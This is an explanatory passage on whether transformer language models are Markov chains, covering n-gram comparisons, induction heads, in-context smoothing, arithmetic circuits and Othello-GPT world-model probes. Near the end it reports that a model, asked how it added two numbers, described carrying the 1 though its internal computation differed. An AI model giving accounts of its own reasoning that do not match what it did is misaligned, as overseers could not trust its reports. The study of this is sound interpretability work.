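Karpathy's model has 12,656 parameters, far more than the eight numbers a table would need. At a realistic size, the table is far larger than the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ full windows, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, each with its own row in the table. A corpus of ten trillion tokens could contain examples of at most 10¹³ of them, and a model with a trillion parameters has one parameter for every 10⁴⁶⁸⁷ rows. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text.

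No corpus could fill such a table and no computer could store it, so the transformer calculates each row on demand. In the last step, as Aboulalaâ describes it, the network multiplies its list of numbers for the context, entry by entry, by the list for each token in the vocabulary. The sum of the products is the token's score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Contexts with similar continuations get similar lists, so an example in one context also changes the predictions in others. For instance, a model of this kind can learn from "chinese food" that "food" may follow "Peruvian".

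Two upper bounds in the 2024 version of *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, by Zekri and colleagues, suggest how much text this sharing saves. The bound on the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible windows for counting, but only in proportion to the size of the vocabulary for a transformer. The transformer bound assumes that training goes perfectly. It also limits only the average error over contexts, weighted by how often they occur in the language, so the model could still be badly wrong about rare ones.

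They also used their formula to predict the error of eight models from the Llama and Gemma families. Within each family, models with a lower predicted error scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is weak support for the theory, because the predicted error falls as the amount of training text grows, and more training text would probably raise the scores anyway.

A more direct experiment gave language models a sequence of states from a Markov chain and compared their predictions for the next state with the true probabilities. Gemma 2B did about as well as a program that counted the transitions in the sequence when the chain had three states, and better when it had 700. The larger chain imitated Brownian motion, which moves in small random steps, so neighbouring states behave alike. Counting can't use this similarity because it treats each state separately, whereas a model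 that treats nearby numbers as similar can learn from every step.

### The class of process and the source of its probabilities

An n-gram model is a Markov chain for the same reason a transformer is. The proof in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies to any rule that assigns next-token probabilities to contexts of a fixed length, whether or not the rule comes from counting. Calling both models Markov chains therefore describes their shared form without specifying where their probabilities come from.

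In a toy example from Zekri and colleagues, sequences consist of 0s and 1s, and the next token is 0 if the last three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. A table for this rule has eight rows. If the rule used the last 1,000 tokens instead, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰¹, but a program that adds up the tokens would still be one line long. The table and the program would define the same Markov chain, but the table would be too large to build, while someone who had read a few examples might guess the program.

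The label "Markov chain" also doesn't distinguish capable systems from incapable ones. Karpathy's network was a Markov chain on the same eight windows both before training, when its predictions were close to coin tosses, and afterwards. An ordinary computer, as Karpathy observes, has a memory full of bits and a processor that determines which memory state comes next. That makes it a finite-state machine, or a Markov chain in which every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. A window of 32,000 tokens takes about 64 kilobytes to store, the same amount of memory as a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. A program that prints random phrases and a program that proves theorems can both run on such a machine, so being finite-state can't explain the difference between them.

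Calling a transformer a Markov chain does imply some limits, and *Transformers as Markov processes* suggests that the finite number of states matters more for these than the order does. Chomsky's argument about nested sentences can be used to check how tight this limit is. Since m levels of nesting need 2^m states, 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states would be enough for about 15,600 levels. A window of 1,000 tokens would run out of room for the opening words long before that. The number of states is no obstacle for sentences that anyone would write, though this doesn't show that the model calculates the right continuation.

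### Long-run behaviour, temperature and repetition

Some of the theory of Markov chains applies to transformers. A transformer normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could get from any full window to any other in K steps. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain therefore has a single stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run frequencies for all the windows. If the model wrote for long enough, the prompt would stop influencing the text.

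The theorem has little bearing on text of ordinary length. Its guaranteed speed of convergence depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. The probabilities of reaching each window add up to 1, so with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows ε can be no larger than 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. The guarantee then takes effect only after a text far longer than anyone could produce, though actual convergence may be faster. Zekri and colleagues graph convergence in real models with ε set to 10⁻⁶, which is possible only for a chain with a million full windows or fewer.

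Two common practices also violate the theorem's assumptions. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before sampling each new one, which makes some windows unreachable and could split the chain into separate parts, like the chains Shannon set aside. Most models can also produce a special token that ends the text, and they usually do so long before the prompt has lost its influence.

The theory is more informative about temperature, a setting that makes the draws more or less random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on 40 digits that followed their odd-or-even rule and measured how long the chain took to reach its stationary distribution. The middle column of this table works out what the setting does to a token that competes with a single alternative and starts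 with a 1% chance:

| Temperature | A 1% chance becomes | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 9.5 billion | more than 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 30 |

The rule may explain why the differences are so large. Following it exactly splits the eight windows into four closed groups: 000 repeats forever, 111 repeats forever, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four follow each other in a cycle. A chain that never broke the rule would stay in the group where it started. The trained model can move between groups only by breaking the rule, which it does extremely rarely at a low temperature.

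Zekri and colleagues also argue that language models get stuck repeating themselves because they reach their stationary distribution. This doesn't follow, because a chain that has reached its stationary distribution keeps moving between states, as Shannon's three-letter language does. Their own results also count against the explanation, since convergence is slowest at low temperatures, where repetition is a familiar problem.

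A simpler argument that the text must loop relies on the number of windows being finite. If the program always takes the most likely token, each window has exactly one successor, so once a window recurs, the text repeats forever. This guarantees a loop within 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ steps, but real models start looping after a few sentences. Aboulalaâ explains that they loop this early because each repetition changes the context in a way that makes the next one more likely. This effect comes from the probabilities that transformers learn, and many other Markov chains don't have it.

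The Markov view works better where the states are whole texts and the chain is short. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly paraphrases or translates its own output, so that each version depends only on the one before. Depending on the model and the starting text, the versions either fall into a cycle or keep changing, and they can become more or less varied.

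### The case for saying it anyway

Shalizi accepts that the label "Markov model" can be used dismissively ("It's Just a Markov Model"), but he also gives the opposite reaction, "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!" People have built Markov models of language for decades, with variable context lengths and many kinds of smoothing, and none came close to what large language models do. Shalizi finds the label useful because it directs attention to what is new, the way the network smooths across contexts.

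Shalizi proposes giving an older method, Lempel-Ziv, as much memory as a large language model and the same training text, then putting it in a chatbot to see how well it does. Lempel-Ziv, the compression method behind gzip, builds a dictionary of the sequences it has processed and encodes new text by referring to them. Since a short code corresponds to a high probability, the dictionary can be used to generate text. In theory, the method's perplexity should approach the best possible value, though Shalizi notes that even the web may not contain enough text for that. The closest published test Shalizi has found used ordinary gzip, which keeps only a small dictionary.

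Shalizi's main worry about finite order is a pattern called the even process, in which 1s always come in runs of even length and 0s in runs of any length. As with Miller and Chomsky's coin tosses, no model of finite order can reproduce it exactly, although one bit of memory, for odd or even, is enough to predict it. Shalizi expects larger models to approximate it with ever longer special cases without ever finding the simple rule. But if a fair coin decides whether each run continues, fewer than one window of 1,000 tokens in 10¹⁵⁰ consists entirely of 1s. Every other window either ends in a 0 or includes the start of the current run of 1s, so the model could work out what can come next by checking whether the run's length is odd or even. Finite order is therefore not a practical problem here. Only experiments can show whether training leads a transformer to the rule or to a collection of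 special cases.

### Notes, tools and further training

Once a token has left the window, it can't directly affect the model's output, but its influence can last because the model may have repeated the information in later tokens. If a story mentions its heroine's name every few hundred words, a model with a window of 1,000 tokens can keep using the name through a whole novel. An order-K model is "memoryless" only in the sense that any earlier information it uses must still be written in the window.

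A model can use chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, to keep track of information from text that has left its window. Suppose a model reading the even process writes "odd" or "even" after each 1 to record the length of the current run. It needs only the previous note and the new token to update the note, so a window of a few tokens is enough for a run of any length. The notes are also tokens, so everything the model writes, taken together, is still a Markov chain of order K. If the program hides the notes from the user, the visible text alone need not be a Markov chain of order K, because the same visible words can come with different notes, which act as a hidden state.

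Tools make a larger difference. When a model searches the web, the results enter the window from outside, and the same search can return something else tomorrow, so the present window no longer determines the probabilities of the next one. Karpathy notes that the finite-state analysis quickly stops applying once outside input arrives, for computers as well as for language models. If the tool is only a notebook or a set of files, counting its contents as part of the state makes the combined system a Markov chain again. But the chain's order in tokens may have no limit, since the model can look up something it wrote a million tokens ago. Shalizi lists a proof by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with an external memory is computationally universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it could carry out any computation.

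Reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers, does not change the chain's order. Aboulalaâ gives the formula for a common version that also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the right answer's probability by e², or about 7.4, and rescaling raises it to 65%, while the window and the set of states stay the same.

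## What transformers do with n-gram statistics

Knowing that a transformer is a Markov chain does not tell us how it computes its probabilities, because a table and a one-line program can define the same chain. Much of what a transformer learns resembles n-gram statistics, but it also generalizes them to similar contexts and can pick up new ones from the prompt.

### Sharing evidence between similar words

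Neural networks could share evidence between contexts well before the transformer existed. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) gave each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, and trained a network to predict the next word from the vectors of the last few words. Their example sentences, "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room", share only the word "in", so word counts from one give almost no information about the other. A network can learn a good deal about one from the other if "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and so do "walking" and "running", because similar inputs lead to similar output probabilities.

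A simplified network with one word of context shows how this works. Suppose its vectors are (1, 0.2) for "cat", (0.9, 0.3) for "dog" and (−0.8, 1) for "bedroom". The word "walks" has two weights. To score "walks" after another word, the network multiplies each weight by the matching number in that word's vector and adds the results, as a transformer does in its last step. Training on the phrase "cat walks" adds a multiple of the vector for "cat" to the weights for "walks". If the multiple is 1, the score of "walks" rises by 1.04 after "cat" and by 0.96 after "dog", and falls by 0.6 after "bedroom".

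Training adjusts the word vectors together with the rest of the network, and words with similar uses, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to end up with similar vectors without anyone specifying the similarity. Pereira's 16 hidden word classes work on the same principle, but vectors allow finer degrees of similarity.

Bengio and colleagues trained their networks on 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus. The best one, averaged with a trigram model, reached a perplexity of 252 on new text, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. Extending the context from two words to four improved one of the networks from 293 to 279, while the best n-gram model stayed at 312. On 14 million words of news the advantage was smaller, at 109 compared with 117. A larger corpus leaves fewer word sequences unseen, so sharing information between similar words helps less. But the researchers also cut this training short,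 because five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors.

Sharing helps only if similar contexts really do have similar continuations. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested this on artificial n-gram sources. In some of them, every context had its own random probabilities, unrelated to those of any other context. In others, a formula calculated the probabilities from vectors for the symbols, so that contexts with similar symbols had similar continuations. The researchers generated 50,000 training strings from each source, with an average length of about 40 symbols. The scores below measure the extra code length per string that results from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones, so lower is better:

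| Contexts | Symbols in the vocabulary | Symbols of context | Best counting method | Transformer | Bengio-style network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 8 | 5 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| unrelated | 16 | 5 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| related | 16 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| related | 64 | 7 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| related | 256 | 11 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

With eight symbols, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, contexts, and the training strings contain about 60 examples of each, which is plenty for counting. With 16 symbols, there are about a million contexts and only two examples of each, so counting does much worse. It still beats the transformer, because examples of one context provide no information about any other. Two of the researchers had already proved that a type of transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the difficulty is in learning these sources from data.

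When the contexts are related, the transformer outperforms counting once there are too many contexts to count. The Bengio-style network does even better, possibly because it receives only the last few symbols, whereas a transformer has to learn which earlier symbols to ignore.

English has both patterns that a model can learn from similar words and sequences that it has to memorize. The words that follow "dog" resemble those that follow "cat", but no similar word provides a clue that "Kong" follows "Hong". This mixture may be one reason why adding n-gram tables to a neural network, as in Engram, improves it.

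### How well n-gram rules describe a transformer

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers' predictions with the statistics of their training text. It uses a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia.

Nguyen's rules use up to seven tokens of context. A rule can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. Here are three of the rules for "the tired dog":

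| Treatment of "tired" | What the rule finds in the training text |
|---|---|
| keep | the tired dog |
| drop | the dog |
| wildcard | the (any token) dog |

Each rule predicts the next token by counting what came after its matches. With seven tokens of context, there are hundreds of different rules.

For every token of some new text, Nguyen calculated the predictions of all the rules and selected the one closest to the transformer's own prediction. The selection therefore depends on the very output that the rule is supposed to match. The table shows how often the selected rule and the transformer had the same top choice:

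| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| one fixed rule: use the longest ending found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| any ending of up to seven tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| the same, with dropped tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| the same, with dropped tokens and wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The 79% and 68% in Nguyen's summary come from the last row. Only the fixed rule in the top row predicts without access to the transformer's output, and it agrees with the transformer about half the time. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules "descriptive" rather than "explanatory". Explaining a prediction requires knowing in advance which rule applies. A system that picked a suitable rule for every token would be doing something that no ordinary n-gram model does.

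With hundreds of rules to choose from, some agreement is bound to be luck. In Nguyen's extreme example, each token in the vocabulary has a rule that always predicts it with certainty. Some rule would then always agree with the transformer's top choice, but the rules would describe nothing, and their predictions would be far from the transformer's probabilities. Nguyen therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. When rules were selected by this measure, the average fell from 47% with the fixed rule to 27% with the full set of rules on TinyStories, and from 60% to 39% on Wikipedia. The extra rules improve the description, but a large gap remains that agreement on the top choice doesn't measure. If a transformer gives "play" a probability of 40% and a rule gives it 95%, they can agree on the top choice and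 still generate quite different text.

Nguyen also trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. When their predictions were similar, one of the n-gram rules was usually close to them, even if the context was rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all five when they disagreed.

Making the transformer larger hardly changed how closely it matched the best rule. On TinyStories, agreement was 79.6% for a model with 160 million parameters and 79.3% for one with 1.4 billion, each after a single pass through the text. The larger model predicted more tokens correctly, 66.9% compared with 63.2%. Nguyen thinks it obvious that current large models go well beyond such rules, for example when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

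### N-gram phases in training

Transformers behave most like simple n-gram models early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. The study used web sentences that were absent from the training data, and compared the probability each snapshot gave to words in those sentences with the words' n-gram probabilities.

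The match with plain word frequency peaked first, followed by the match with pairs, then triples, and so on up to runs of five words. After each peak the models moved away from the shorter n-grams, and the larger models moved further. Nguyen found much the same on TinyStories, where the transformer eventually moved away from rules with four tokens of context or fewer while it kept approaching those with six or seven. The peaks probably came in this order because a word or a pair recurs far more often in training than any particular run of five words.

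Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from a weighted sum of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. When the influence of frequency was greatest, the sum accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. It accounted for less later in training, but it never fell below half after the first steps.

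These are correlations, and any good predictor of English would show some of them. A word that often follows a phrase in one corpus will usually follow it often in another, so a model could match the counts without having learned by counting. The fit also fell furthest in the largest models, as they were increasingly outperforming the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

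### Induction heads

The counts in these comparisons all come from the training text, but a transformer can also use patterns that appear only in its prompt. Its layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of head that continues repeated sequences.

Take the prompt "oar fig tax moss oar fig", in which someone has chosen four words at random and begun to repeat them. The transformer predicts "tax" as follows:

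1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The list of numbers at "tax" now records that the previous token was "fig".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the final "fig", with these records. The record at "tax" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the token it has found there, which raises the probability of "tax" as the next token.

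After "tax", the same steps produce "moss". They work for any tokens because the parameters encode the comparison and the copying rather than particular pairs of words.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A long random sequence is very unlikely to occur in a corpus, so a model that repeats such sequences correctly can't be relying on memory. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives a similar reason for using random tokens: they keep ordinary token statistics from confounding the result.

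The process needs at least two layers in practice, because the records must exist before the induction head can search them. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. The models also became much better at using long contexts during this period, as measured by comparing their predictions of the 500th token with those of the 50th. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the benefit of context.

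Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which researchers removed the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest on this kind of matching. The models became much worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less damage.

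### Matching longer contexts

The head in the example matches one token, so it acts as a bigram table built from the prompt. If "fig" had occurred twice, with a different word after it each time, one token of context would not be enough to choose between the two words. An obvious way to match k tokens is to use k heads in the early layer, each copying a token from a different distance.

Researchers study how transformers estimate probabilities from context by using artificial Markov sources, with a new set of random probabilities for every sequence. A transformer can't learn these probabilities in training, so it has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The models of Svete and colleagues had a different task, because they could learn one fixed source from 50,000 strings.

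Earlier experiments had suggested that shallow transformers with one head per layer could only match single tokens. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, trained such models for longer and found that two layers could learn sources of order 4 and three layers could learn sources of order 8, the highest order they tried. They also proved that three layers can represent the counting method for any order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each, and cites an earlier proof that a single layer would have to be exponentially wider to represent it even for order 1.

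One attention head can combine several tokens by adding their vectors with weights of 1, 3, 9 and so on, from newest to oldest. The sequence A, B, A gives 10 parts A and 3 parts B, while A, A, B gives 12 parts A and 1 part B. Every sequence of a given length produces a different mixture, so the transformer can compare whole contexts by comparing mixtures, but longer contexts require more precise numbers.

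These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a result about training only for order 1, in a simplified transformer.

### Smoothing within the prompt

A prompt is short, so its last few tokens have often not appeared together earlier in it, which leaves no counts to base a prediction on. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head can work around this by giving some weight to partial matches.

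Their method compares the last k tokens of the prompt with the k tokens before each earlier position, and counts in how many places the two agree. The more places agree, the more weight the token at that position gets. In the simplest version, the probability that the next token is m is

P(m) = Σₘ e^(β × matches) / Σ e^(β × matches)

The lower sum runs over every position that has k tokens before it, and the upper sum runs only over those that hold m. The number β sets how much each match counts.

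Suppose the prompt is ABCCBAACAB, k is 2 and each match multiplies the weight by 10. The last two letters are A and B. Eight positions have two letters before them:

| Letters that match | Weight | Letters at these positions |
|---|---|---|
| both | 100 | C |
| one | 10 | A, C, A |
| neither | 1 | C, B, A, B |

C gets a total weight of 111, A gets 21 and B gets 2. Dividing by the sum, 134, gives probabilities of 0.83 for C, 0.16 for A and 0.015 for B. Plain counting would give C a probability of 1, because C followed AB the only time it occurred before.

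The formula gives the plain frequency of each letter when β is zero, and only the closest matches matter when β is very large. At intermediate values, it blends longer and shorter contexts much as interpolation does, except that the blend depends on how many matches the prompt contains. When there is no full match, the formula relies on partial matches, as in backoff. But it also uses matches that classical smoothing ignores, such as a pair that agrees only in its older letter. Nguyen's wildcard rules also use such matches.

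Many transformers place a special token at the start of every text. D'Angelo and colleagues show that an induction head can use this token to add the same small amount to every token's total, which works like add-one smoothing with an adjustable amount. In the example, adding 3 for each letter would raise B's probability from 0.015 to 5/143, or 0.035.

One test of the theory used small two-layer transformers, trained on sources with five symbols in which the probabilities of the next symbol depended on the previous two. In one experiment, the probabilities for each context were random and independent, and the best possible method was to add a constant to the counts. Transformers with the start token came close to this ideal, as did those without it, which spread weight over partial matches.

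In another experiment, contexts with the same latest symbol had similar next-symbol probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The transformers clearly beat every version of add-constant smoothing that the researchers tried. A transformer with every parameter set by the theory, except the weights for matching the older and the newer symbol, did as well as the fully trained models. The trained models' attention weights also showed the expected pattern, with one layer copying earlier symbols and the next comparing contexts. The trained models gave more weight to a match on the newer symbol, which was more informative here.

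These sources have only 25 contexts, so the results don't establish that large language models use the same formula. The results do fit the finding in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* that the heads of large models match patterns in a "fuzzy" way.

### Corpus counts, prompt counts and other computation

A transformer's prediction can reflect counts from the training corpus, counts from the prompt or some other computation. After "she was born", the word "in" is likely because it often follows those words in the training text. After "oar fig tax moss oar fig", the word "tax" is likely because it followed "oar fig" earlier in the prompt. The model learned this method of counting during training, but the counts themselves come from the prompt.

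A fixed n-gram table can't count within the prompt, but an n-gram model could do so with a second table that it fills from the prompt. This model could also repeat random words, so induction heads alone are limited evidence that transformers differ in kind from n-gram models.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that are harder to imitate in this way. These heads copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its separate tokens, and models rely on them to translate single words. When the researchers switched off the ordinary induction heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Counting the prompt's tokens can't produce a paraphrase that uses words missing from the prompt, and the passage as a whole may never have occurred in the corpus. Circuits for arithmetic and for recalling facts in several steps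 are clearer examples of computation that isn't counting in either the prompt or the corpus.

Nguyen's figures don't measure how large each share is. The rules, which use only statistics from the training text, failed to match the transformer's top choice for 21% of tokens on TinyStories and 32% on Wikipedia. Some of those tokens could be names that the transformer copied from earlier in the same document. Even when a rule matches, the transformer may have reached the same answer in a different way. If an article about France mentions "the capital, Paris" twice, a model could produce the second "Paris" from corpus statistics, from the earlier mention or from both. To find out which, researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing the first "Paris" with another city or by switching off the induction heads.

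## Why a table of word sequences fails on reasoning tasks

A model that counts word sequences can only find an answer that has already appeared in the corpus or earlier in the prompt. This is enough to complete "The capital of Texas is", because that sequence is common. But reasoning tasks, such as adding two long numbers or naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, depend on combining parts of the prompt, and the corpus may not contain that combination.

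### Too little context or no entry

After "Mira has 38 beads. She loses 9 and buys 14. How many beads does Mira have now? Mira has", the next token should be 43. If Mira starts with 52 beads, it should be 57. The two versions end in the same 16 words, so a table with 16 words of context or fewer gives the same probabilities for both, and its top answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

With 17 words of context, the table can distinguish the versions, but it needs a row for each. If the three numbers go up to 999 and there are 1,000 possible names and 1,000 things to count, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴ versions in which the person doesn't lose more than they have. A corpus of ten trillion tokens could hold about 500 billion problems of this length, or one version in 1,000, even if it contained nothing else. When the row is missing, the 38 is one of the first words the ∞-gram model drops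 from the context.

Treating similar words alike solves part of the problem, because the answer is the same whatever Mira's name is and whatever she collects. But 38 and 39 also occur in similar contexts, and replacing one with the other changes the answer. A model that treats them as nearly the same may get the size of the answer about right but the last digit wrong.

### Addition with 200 rows

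There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs to add. A corpus of 5 × 10¹² tokens would contain fewer than one in ten million of these sums, even if a different one started at every token.

Schoolchildren manage with a much smaller table. In column addition, each step depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2, or 200, cases. Here is 478 + 356:

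| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit to write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| hundreds | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The same 200 cases are enough for numbers of any length. Column addition is therefore also a lookup table, but its rows represent something more useful than sequences of tokens. Ten columns of digits can take 10²⁰ forms, but the next column needs only a carry of 0 or 1 from them. The word-sequence table lacks a suitable state, like the one that lets Chomsky's three-state machine match the last letter to the first, and more memory would only add rows for longer word sequences.

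The usual way of writing a sum makes the carry hard to track. The first digit of 4,999,999,999 + 5,000,000,000 is 9. If the second number ends in 1 instead, the answer is 10,000,000,000, which starts with 1. A model that writes its answer from left to right needs the carry from every column before it can write anything. It also has to match digits about ten places apart.

### What chain of thought changes

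Written steps, or chain of thought, can put the missing state into the text. Suppose someone has laid out the columns of a sum from right to left, and the model only has to write a digit and a carry after each pair. When it reaches "7 5", the carry from the previous column is the token just before the pair. An n-gram table with 200 rows and three tokens of context could add two numbers of any length this way.

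A table indexed by the last few tokens could not lay out an addition problem in columns. Starting from "478 + 356", it would have to copy the 8 and the 6, then the 7 and the 5. The position of the next digit depends on how long the numbers are and how many columns are already done. The last few tokens don't contain this information, and a table with a context long enough to include the whole sum would need a row for every sum. A transformer can use an attention head to retrieve a digit from elsewhere in the prompt, much as an induction head retrieves a word.

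Mira's problem works the same way. Once the text reads "38 − 9 =", a large corpus probably contains the answer, and a short context is enough to find it. But writing "38 − 9" requires picking the right numbers out of the story and recognising that losing beads calls for subtraction.

Written steps also let a transformer carry out more operations in sequence. Its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do before producing a token, but each token it writes starts another pass through the layers, with the earlier results now in the context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that these extra passes add to whatever reasoning the model does within a single pass. A model that can take two steps for each one it writes could reason twice as deep, in a chain of the same length, as a model that takes only one.

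A token with no content can help a transformer do arithmetic. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a blank token before each digit of the answer. It represented the carry at the blank token's position.

### Learning a rule from part of a table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a small experiment to show in detail how a transformer can learn a whole table from some of its rows. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained one-layer transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The main transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

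A count table would have had no entry for the 70% of pairs left out of training. At first the transformer did little better on them, getting most of them wrong even though it answered every training pair correctly. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out the transformer's method from its parameters. It represents each number as a turn of a dial with 113 marks and adds two numbers by combining their turns. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's turn and the combined turn. The cosine is 1 when the two turns match. On a dial where each unit is one mark, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The transformer therefore uses five dials, on which one unit is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. If all five count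 equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the calculation, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This is strong evidence about one tiny network, trained on a single kind of problem and no language. The jump in accuracy also depended on a training rule that penalises large parameters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which other training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

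### Tracking a board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the current board to tell which moves are legal. Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same board, and a table of move sequences would give each sequence its own row.

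In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves without giving it the rules. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open on C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

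To look for the board inside the transformer, the researchers trained small programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained transformer. The researchers also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour. The predicted moves then shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board, even though the moves in the prompt had not changed.

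This probe was nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might itself compute the board from simpler information. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong labels. The transformer represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe can recover the board in that form.

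Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a program can predict 80% of the board's squares correctly from who placed each disc, ignoring changes of colour. The original linear probe got only 74% right, so its score is no evidence that the transformer tracks the board. The "mine" or "yours" probe got 99% and closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and a perfect score.

Othello-GPT did less well when trained on about 112,000 championship games, with 5% of its top choices illegal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that, for most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, a model trained on real games treated the two differently. The same paper found that large language models can solve some logic puzzles about seating arrangements without consistently tracking which arrangements are still possible. A high score is therefore weak evidence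 that a model tracks the state correctly. However, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout represented in seven other language models trained on Othello.

### Addition in large language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also looks for such circuits, but in a model trained on ordinary text, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

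Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other looks up the last digit, since 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both. The second path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as column addition does, but the rough estimate replaces the carry. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which shows that a model's account of its steps can differ from the calculation behind its answer.

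The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation, it helped to predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. A word-sequence table would need separate rows for all these texts, but the model uses the same addition feature in each.

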